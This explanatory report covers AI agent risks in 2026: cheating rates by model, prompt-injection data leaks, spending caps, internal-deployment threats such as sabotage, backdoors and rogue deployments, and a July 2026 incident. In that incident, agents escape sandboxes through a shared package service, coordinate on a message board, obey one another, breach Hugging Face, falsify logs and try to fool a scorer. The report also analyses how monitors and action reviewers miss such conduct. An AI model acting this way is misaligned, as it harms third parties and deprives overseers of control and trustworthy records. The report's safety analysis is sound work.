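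*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases from tests and real use, includes 25 in which an agent both overstepped its authority and acted deceptively. A business therefore learns little by asking an agent whether it followed the rules, and does better to check the result and the agent's logs. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

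### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's tracker, the broadest comparison between models, measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists three kinds of behaviour that count as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

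| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little because Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

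Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, which can hide large differences between them. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A business whose daily work resembled that scenario would see much more cheating than the score implies. Other businesses might see less cheating than in the tests if their tasks offer fewer tempting shortcuts.

A low cheating rate also does not mean that a model resists attackers. Google's Gemini 4 models resisted prompt injection best, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had the seven lowest cheating rates. A business whose agent reads strangers' e-mail might reasonably choose a different model from one whose agent only edits internal code.

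Some apparent cheating comes from unclear instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told the earlier GPT-6 Astra that the test measured its ability to play chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed it. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out outside help, and the model did not use the program in any of five games. Spelling out what an agent may not do takes little effort and evidently can help a lot, though the PocketOS agent had explicit rules and broke them.

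Cheating rates measured in agents working alone may also be too low for agents working in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. A business that runs agents in teams should therefore remove rejected cheats from the shared record, because agents can still copy a cheat that is only marked as rejected.

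### Leaks between systems and customers

Companies usually keep confidential data in separate systems with separate permissions. An agent that can read several of these systems may carry information from one to another. For example, an agent asked to draft a reply to a supplier might search the company's files for background, find a note on the highest price the company would pay, and include that price in the reply. This leak involves no attacker, and every step looks like normal work.

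An attacker can make an AI agent leak a company's internal data. Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* describes research by Smart Labs AI and the University of Augsburg on agents that search both internal files and the web. One manipulated web page was enough to make an agent retrieve internal data and send it to a remote server, while the user thought they had asked for a routine search.

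An AI agent that serves many customers can leak one customer's information to another. For example, a support agent might look up orders through a single database account that can read everyone's records. Each customer's address is then protected only by the model's judgement about who is asking, and someone who gives another customer's name and order number may be able to get that customer's address. Notes that the agent saves from one conversation can also turn up in another. The business can prevent much of this by having the database return only the logged-in customer's records.

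The developer's classifiers offer little protection against leaks of private or confidential information because they detect content that is dangerous in itself, such as instructions for a weapon. Only the business knows whether including a home address or a price in a particular e-mail is harmless or a serious breach.

### Employees and unapproved agents

An employee can misuse an agent that has wider access than the employee does. For example, a company might let an agent read personnel files so that it can answer questions about leave. An employee could then ask it to compare the salaries of two colleagues. The database would return the figures because the agent's account has permission, and its log would record that the agent read the files but not who asked. The company can fix both problems by limiting the agent to the permissions of whoever is asking and recording that person's name.

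Other employees use agents that the company never approved. They install one on a work laptop or connect a personal chat account to a work mailbox. The agent can reach much of what the employee can, including keys left in files, as one was at PocketOS. The company may have no record of what the agent does and no agreement with the agent's supplier about the data. It may not find out about the agent until something goes wrong, and may then be unable to tell which files the agent read.

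Sista AI cites a 2026 survey of 750 technology leaders in which 54% said their organisations had experienced or suspected a security incident involving an AI agent. The figure is hard to interpret because it includes suspected incidents. It could also miss incidents involving agents that respondents did not know about.

### How responsibility is split

The developer trains the model and runs the classifiers. The business decides what the agent can reach, what data it sees and which actions need a person's approval. Each has information the other lacks.

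| | Developer | Business customer |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Training, classifiers and new versions of the model | Permissions, data and approvals |
| Can usually see | Requests and replies passing through the model, and patterns across many customers | The systems the agent changed, and whether the work was right |
| Usually cannot see | What a key unlocks, whether a database is live, whether a customer is owed a refund | How training shaped the model, exactly what the classifiers block, attacks on other customers |

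The deletion request at PocketOS included a volume's identification number but not the fact that the volume held live data, so Anthropic could not have known this from the request alone. PocketOS could not inspect the training that made the model likely to guess. Cursor supplied the harness, and Railway accepted the request. Crane blames those two companies and leaves Anthropic's share of the blame for later. He says less about the role of his own company, PocketOS, which kept a powerful key where the agent could find it.

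A business can download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and run it on its own computers. Confidential data then need not go to the developer, but the business has to supply its own classifiers, and no developer is watching for attacks across many customers. The model may also need closer monitoring. The four open-weight models in Gray Swan's cheating test cheated in between 16.6% and 44.1% of runs, and InternetUA reports that open models were much worse than closed ones at resisting prompt injection.

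### Customers with fewer restrictions

Some businesses need help that the classifiers block for everyone else. A security company may want working attack code to test a client's defences, and a drug company may need detailed answers about viruses. Vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2 for such work, while ordinary customers get Fable 5.2.

The difference hardly matters for the accidents described above. Classifiers that detect hacking and biology requests are not designed to stop an agent from deleting its own company's database or paying the wrong refund, so both kinds of customer need the same limits on their agents' permissions.

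The developer vets an organisation, but misuse is still possible because any employee with a login can then get answers to questions that Fable would refuse. An outsider who hijacks the agent through prompt injection gets the same help. The customer therefore has to do some of the work that classifiers do elsewhere, by deciding which staff may use the model and checking what they ask for.

Security testing carries a further risk, because a model that goes outside the agreed limits can attack a third party's computers. The AI Security Institute measured its cheating rates in hacking tests with set limits, so they are more relevant to security companies than to most customers. Not every cheat would affect a third party, but at rates of 9–14%, a security company can't rely on the model to stay within a client's network.

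### A refund agent with and without a cap

The value of limits is easiest to see when the loss is money. A hypothetical online shop has $400,000 in its payment account and pays about 40 refunds a day. The refunds average $35, and only two or three a day exceed $100. An AI agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues the refunds. The finance team checks the account every morning.

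At first, the shop gives the agent full access to the account. A prompt injection, a misread policy or a dishonest employee could lead the agent to pay out everything before the morning check. The largest possible loss, ignoring new sales, is $400,000. A line in the system prompt telling the agent never to refund more than $100 would make such a loss less likely but wouldn't reduce the maximum, because nothing enforces the rule.

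The shop then sets limits in the payment system itself. The agent can refund up to $100 at a time and $2,000 a day, and a person must approve anything above either limit.

| Agent's access | Largest possible loss in a day |
|---|---|
| Full account access | $400,000 |
| Cap of $100 per refund, no daily limit | $400,000, through 4,000 refunds |
| Cap of $100 per refund and $2,000 a day, with human approval above either | $2,000, plus anything a person wrongly approves |

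The daily limit matters most, since an agent can issue thousands of small refunds quickly. Frequent checks also matter, because even with the limit, losses could reach $14,000 if the finance team looked at the account only once a week.

Human approval adds its own risk. If someone wrongly approves a $5,000 refund, the day's largest possible loss rises to $7,000. Such a mistake is more likely if the approver sees only the agent's summary, because an attacker who controls the agent also controls the summary. The approver should see the original order and payment. With two or three requests a day, the approver has time to check each one properly. A cap of $10 would send most of the 40 refunds to a person, who might soon start approving them without reading them.

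The limits reduce the possible loss without changing the model. Even the model that cheats least in Gray Swan's tests could lose the shop $400,000 if it had full access. Under the limits, the model that cheats most could lose at most $2,000 a day unless a person made a mistake, although it would probably lose money more often. The limits don't protect customers' privacy, however. An agent that can read every order could leak them all without issuing a refund, so the shop also has to restrict which orders the agent can look up.

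## Risks inside the developing company

The shop in the refund example can cap its losses because it knows in advance what its agent needs to do. An AI developer finds it harder to limit the agents that help with its research. They need code, data and a lot of computing power to be useful, and their work goes into the next model.

### Why the newest models work inside first

A new model spends its first weeks or months inside the company partly because testing takes time and partly because it may be worth more there than anywhere else. Stix and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Apollo Research, point out that an AI company's scarcest labour is its own researchers. If a model can do part of their job, the company can run many copies of it at once. Keeping the model private also stops competitors from using it to speed up their own research.

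AI companies were keeping models in-house before today's agents existed. Stix and colleagues cite an Anthropic employee who said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, its speech generator, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed another internal system, called Model 2. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and noticeably better at many internal tasks. Anthropic had not run its full set of pre-release tests on the model.

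Frontier models can now do far more work inside the developing company than earlier models could, even in a shorter period. Anthropic had Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, compared with six months for GPT-4 at OpenAI. GPT-4 could do little work by itself, but agents in 2026 can finish in hours some jobs that take an engineer days.

The model's work inside the developing company includes writing and reviewing code, some of which trains other models. The model also runs experiments and generates training data, such as worked solutions for a later model. It tests other models by grading their answers or looking for dangerous behaviour.

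### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. According to a figure cited by Stix and colleagues, AI wrote more than a quarter of Google's new code in 2024.

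AI's share of the code overstates its share of the work, since people still have to decide what to build. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

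Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

Agents have also run a more open-ended project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

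Choosing what to do next is still harder for the models. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked Claude models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, but Anthropic had deliberately picked bad choices, which are easier to improve on. In 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

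For the company as a whole, the best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, summarises the findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the capabilities of Anthropic's models advanced about twice as fast as in the year before, and AI is probably most of the reason the faster pace has lasted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the estimate's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

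Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Outsiders can see the measured doubling but cannot check METR's reasons for attributing it to AI.

### Damage to the next model

The current model helps to make the next one, so it can pass on its faults. Suppose a developer has its current model label thousands of transcripts as good or bad behaviour, then trains the next model on the labels. If the current model marks some deceptive transcripts as good, the next one may learn to deceive in similar cases. It may then pass on the fault if it labels the training data for the model after that. Testing can fail in a similar way if the current model grades the next one's answers and passes some that it should fail.

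A model could do this deliberately if it were misaligned, meaning that training had left it with goals its developer did not intend. One of Anthropic's risk reports lists eight ways a model might cause such harm. Four concern AI research and future models: doing poor work across safety research, sabotaging a particular safety project, hiding backdoors in code to help later misaligned models, and poisoning those models' training data. Poor work on safety research may be the hardest to recognise, because research often fails even when it is done in good faith.

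The evidence for deliberate sabotage comes from simulations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues had frontier models act as autonomous agents in invented high-stakes situations. In some cases the agents secretly changed code, and in others they mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later, which is close to the example above. The simulations show that models can behave this way, but provide little evidence of how often they would do so in a real training run.

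A model can cause accidental damage without having a hidden goal, and a mild form of this has already happened. The OpenAI agent that copied a software library instead of recreating it was rewarded for copying, and training strengthened the habit. Nobody intended this, and the agent did not need a plan for its successors.

In an earlier report, Anthropic rated the risk of significant harm from misalignment as very low, though higher than for previous models. In August 2026 the company raised its rating for high-stakes settings to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). According to The Next Web, senior people inside the company argued both for and against the change. The labels have no numbers attached, so the size of the increase is unclear.

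### Rogue deployments

A rogue deployment is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. One could begin when an agent with access to the company's computing cluster starts other agents that nobody asked for. A small rogue deployment might only waste computing power until someone noticed and stopped it. In a much worse case, the agents would copy the model's weights to computers outside the company, where its staff could not shut the model down. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* warns that companies use their models to write some of the security code meant to contain them.

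METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside the companies developing them had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was advancing.

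| | What METR wanted to know | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Means | What harmful actions could agents take? | Agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks, if progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent. |
| Motive | Might agents attempt such actions? | On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no extreme action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. |
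| Opportunity | Could an attempt succeed despite the safeguards? | Monitoring systems caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. The most advanced models still needed to reason in ordinary language on hard tasks, which helps people to check them. |

To assess the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to mimic sunlight (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). In one benchmark, MirrorCode, agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and they can complete some that would take a person weeks.

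To judge motive, METR collected incidents from the companies' public safety documents, private reports and its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and what the agent did to avoid detection. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment, so its finding does not depend on experiments like those of Lynch and colleagues.

It found that the agents' motive was mostly to finish the task at hand. That could be enough to start a small rogue deployment, for example if an agent launched extra copies of itself to finish a difficult job. The agents would have less reason to keep the deployment going once the job was done.

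METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. This is reassuring only if the company investigates, and it may not do so until something makes it suspicious.

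The terms on which the companies took part weaken the evidence. Any company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the release of its private information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and then left. Companies could also redact or anonymise details about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

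METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, partly because its work depends on good relationships with them. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the verdict. As a result, readers cannot tell whether one company's safeguards were much worse than the others'. But METR was more independent than under some earlier arrangements, because the companies had no right to approve the public report.

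The findings describe early 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but this had apparently not appeared by early December. The clearest real case of agents breaking out of their limits, the Hugging Face incident, happened in July, after the assessment.

In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. METR also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review covers AI-run research rather than rogue deployments, so it does not update the earlier verdict.

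### Stolen models and misuse by staff

A model's weights are files, so an outsider who breaks into the company's network may be able to copy them. The thief can then run the model without the developer's classifiers or account checks, and can train it further to remove its refusals. The developer cannot recall the copy or control how it is used.

An unreleased model is an especially attractive target because it may be well ahead of public ones in hacking or biology. Defenders have also had no chance to prepare for what it can do. Acharya and Delaney argue in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that the industry's security is probably not good enough to stop sophisticated attackers such as nation states. Stix and colleagues add that intruders could secretly run their own jobs on the company's computers without taking the weights. These are projections based on the value of the models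 and the strength of the defences, not measurements of how often thieves succeed.

An employee already has some of the access that a thief would have to break in to get. Stix and colleagues describe a rogue employee who uses an internal model directly for harm, or who exploits a next-generation system for personal ends. The employee could also make small changes to the data or tests in a training run so that later models carry a hidden loyalty to that person, which would remain even if the employee were dismissed.

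Nobody has shown that this has happened, but there is a milder example of an insider's influence. In early 2025 there were reports that the system prompt of xAI's Grok 3 contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and an xAI engineer seemingly confirmed the reports. Outsiders had a chance to find the instruction because Grok 3 was a public product, which they would not have with a model that only the company's staff can use.

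Contractors widen the group of people with access. The Next Web reported that Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off. The blog post on Anthropic's August risk report describes an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers that it had failed to notice. Missing filters are not evidence that any contractor sought dangerous help. But few companies could know the people behind 133 million chats well, which weakens the argument that a company can relax its safeguards internally because it knows its users.

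### Runaway progress and hidden power

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues described two scenarios that could follow if AI took over AI research with little outside oversight. In one, people lose control of the AI systems, and in the other, only a small group of people keeps control.

Loss of control begins with faster progress. In one hypothetical example, better methods normally make training three times as efficient each year, so a developer can reach the same performance with a third of the computing power. With AI doing much of the research, the yearly gain becomes ninefold. Efficiency then grows by a factor of 9ᵗ over *t* years, and since 9^0.5 = 3, the company makes a normal year's progress in six months.

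Doing the same work in half the time doubles the rate of progress, though they call it a tripling. Tripling the rate would mean a 27-fold gain each year and a normal year's progress in four months. The hypothetical pace, read as a doubling, is close to what METR has since estimated for Anthropic, but METR's estimate covers all capabilities, not just efficiency.

Faster progress leaves less time to test each model before a better one replaces it. Stix and colleagues imagine a model with a broad mission to improve AI research. It cuts training costs to a third, so its developers give it more resources and freedom. It then runs into ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goal. Working around these obstacles helps it succeed and earn rewards, so it learns to gather resources and avoid oversight. Eventually it controls so much of the company's infrastructure that staff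 may be unable to regain control.

The early part of this story has some support. METR found that agents overstep their limits to complete hard tasks, and the copied software library shows that training can reward such behaviour. The later part, in which a model seeks power for the long term, is still a projection.

The scenario also requires AI to do nearly all of the research, but people still do an important part of it. At Anthropic, they decide which problems matter and which results to trust. Their review of code has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more of it. The slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. If people must do 10% of the work at their usual speed, the whole can go at most ten times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. If their share falls to 5%, the limit rises to twenty times.

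Computing power is another limit, because researchers have to test their ideas and large experiments need many chips. Cotra uses a simple model to estimate how much faster researchers must work for overall progress to double. An AI model's capabilities depend on the computing power used in training and the quality of the methods. Suppose each had supplied half of past progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If methods had supplied two thirds of past progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

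Next, she assumes that labour and computing power matter equally in finding better methods:

Rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so by Cotra's rough estimate, AI may now have to make researchers ten times faster to make the company's progress twice as fast.

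Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits Cotra's estimate. But Cotra assumed how much computing power matters rather than measuring it, and staff may overestimate their own gains. If computing power matters less than she assumes, a smaller gain in labour would double the pace of progress, and further gains would speed it up more.

These limits may slow the acceleration without stopping it. Mowshowitz writes that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent progress from speeding up further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. Anthropic suggests that models may develop good research judgement with time, as they have other skills. The need for human steering would then be temporary, and computing power might be the main remaining limit.

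A company could gain a great deal of power even if its models never escaped its control. Stix and colleagues' second scenario starts with a company using its best model to speed up research while rivals see only older products. If two companies start level and one doubles its pace of research, it will be a year ahead after one year. The lead would be about four months at the low end of METR's range and about two years at the high end. The real gap is probably smaller because rivals use AI too, but neither they nor governments could easily measure it.

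Stix and colleagues now seem to overstate the risk that outsiders might see no warning. They argue that a company could make these gains through software without buying more hardware, but if experiments need as much computing power as Cotra assumes, rapid progress would be hard to sustain without more chips. Some information has also come out. Cotra notes that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. California, New York and the EU also expect developers to report on the risks of internal use.

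Looking only at public models can still be misleading. Mowshowitz argues that they are consistent with a single jump in ability when Mythos appeared and no lasting change in the pace of progress. The continuing acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included.

At the extreme, Stix and colleagues describe a company with hacking and intelligence analysis abilities that normally only states have. A government might come to depend on the company for important operations. An executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to the newest model could then use it for their own ends, or even to seize power. Armed forces that relied on AI would be especially vulnerable if the systems had hidden loyalties or if the group could hack them.

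An AI-assisted coup is the most speculative route to harm. It requires models that outperform top experts at tasks such as persuasion, military command and hacking, and a small group that nobody else can check. It should still be taken seriously because coups have usually needed many people to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or warn others. AI systems that followed the group's orders would remove much of that protection.

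## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

During a routine test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandboxes, broke into Hugging Face's servers and took private data without any person telling them to. Both companies and a team of outside investigators have published accounts of the incident, whereas much of the other evidence on internal risks comes from simulations and projections.

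The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact the others. But the sandboxes shared one service that supplied software packages. The agents used this service first to leave messages for each other and then to get out of their sandboxes.

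### Two months of warnings

The first messages appeared in training, weeks before the break-in. On 12 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent missing a file it needed left a note on the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began writing their own. Some of their tasks were unintentionally impossible because they required files or web pages that the sandbox blocked.

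| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet | One internal OpenAI team noticed both |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package service | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but OpenAI let the run continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
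| 8–10 July | Started a new message board, regained internet access and found Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI did not detect this at the time |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate |
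| 20–21 July | | OpenAI made the connection, told Hugging Face and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July |

On 27 June, on-call staff already knew that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network, but advised that the run did not need to stop. When the service failed a week later, the leaders of the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. They repaired the flaws they had found and restarted the tests. The agents still had the same kind of tasks and the same habits from training, and shortly after midnight on 8 July they were back on the internet. OpenAI (2026) concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

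### The break-in

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents used exposed credentials and newly discovered flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from one server to administrator-level access across several clusters. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for other systems, including the company's messaging platform. They had also taken over an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack.

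Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack by an autonomous AI system whose underlying model the company could not identify. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but it had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and check whether the attack had reached customers' data.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI's alert came two days later and concerned an attack on its own research systems. Agents from another unreleased model had used keys and code that the earlier agents left behind to regain administrator access. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account, and the two companies realised they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI also removed 22 administrator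 accounts that agents had created for themselves.

Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events for its investigation. The commercial frontier models it first tried blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender submitting attack code for analysis from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Production safeguards therefore delayed a company that was defending itself against agents running without them.

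### What the agents wanted

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 agent transcripts, including their chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers.

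OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the answers online. According to METR, however, the agents had worked out within hours how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and it led them to expect the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without using the intended flaw. They hoped that private data at Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, but METR had no time to check these labels closely.

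The agents wrongly believed that the scorer checked for cheating. OpenAI's version did not, so they could have passed days earlier by submitting the flags they had calculated. The attack did not improve their scores. Because they believed in the check, they put far more work into hiding their cheating rather than stopping.

The agents organised themselves quickly. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and others passed work on in turn. Some risked failing their own task to run an experiment that could only help the others. Of 533 agents already on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

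Many of the agents recognised that they had no permission. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed another's plan to e-mail the owner of a private dataset. But ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. No agent alerted a person, and METR's search found only three to six that considered doing so.

In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents also falsified the record to show a different command from the one that had run. Every case METR found was a small test of the technique. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the monitors use a separate log from the transcripts OpenAI gave METR.

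The transcripts were so long that METR used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to do most of the reading. METR noticed no lies in the copies' analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them.

### Why the agents went so far

The model behind most of the attack was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few staff used it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) shows that OpenAI at first called it a "pre-release" model. The company later described it as a prototype it did not intend to release. A safety rule that applies only when a developer prepares a release would not have covered it.

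Many agents also had tasks they could not complete. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one of the other 700.

At least some of the unsolved tasks have no legitimate solution, because the vulnerability an agent must use does not let it reach the flag. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of tasks have this problem. That is more than the share of tasks no model had solved, so either the estimate is too high or models had solved some of these tasks by other means.

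An agent given an impossible task can give up or cheat, and these agents rarely gave up. To measure their full ability, OpenAI let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and join the message board.

Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and was rewarded. Such out-of-bounds probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly steady in that run, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks agents carried this habit over from legitimate training in which they work as a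 team.

Agents were also too ready to accept instructions from each other. One hesitated to run commands on Hugging Face's servers because doing so was outside its task. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and ran the commands.

### With and without production safeguards

OpenAI had left its production safeguards off so that they would not mask the models' abilities. After the incident, the company examined what those safeguards would have done.

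| Safeguard | During the test | What OpenAI found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for dangerous hacking requests | Off | They would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym output as unsafe |
| Production system prompt and harness | Absent; research models usually get a short, generic prompt | They could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold |
| Automated action review | Absent | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
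| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Did not cover these evaluations | The version in place by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in |

The hundredfold reduction matters most for comparing settings, because it comes from changing what surrounds a model, not the model itself. However, OpenAI's technical report describes it inconsistently. One passage attributes it to ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt. A later passage attributes it to the harness and system prompt of the coding agent Codex, and puts the remaining tendency at less than 1% of the baseline, which is the same reduction. OpenAI may have tested both products, or one passage may name the wrong one. This matters to customers because Codex runs commands on a computer, while a chatbot mostly produces text.

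A hundredfold cut in attempts would also not necessarily reduce the damage as much. If the cut had applied evenly to the 700 or so agents that joined the attack, about seven would have remained. Seven agents could not have divided the work as hundreds did. But a single agent found the exposed credentials and made the first breach of Hugging Face's servers, so even a few could have done some harm.

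In Codex's automated action review, a model checks actions that need extra permissions and blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. How much this helps depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose an attack takes ten dangerous actions and the reviewer has a 20% chance of missing each one. If the first flag ends the run, the agent has about a one in ten million chance of completing all ten. If a flag only blocks the action and the agent may try again, it will need about 50 attempts on average to complete all ten, and a model trained for persistence may well make them. Both figures assume the misses are independent, but in practice an agent that finds something the reviewer overlooks can keep using it.

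Hindsight probably improved the chain-of-thought monitoring result, because OpenAI had tuned its detection to the behaviour seen in the incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June the staff who received one let the run continue.

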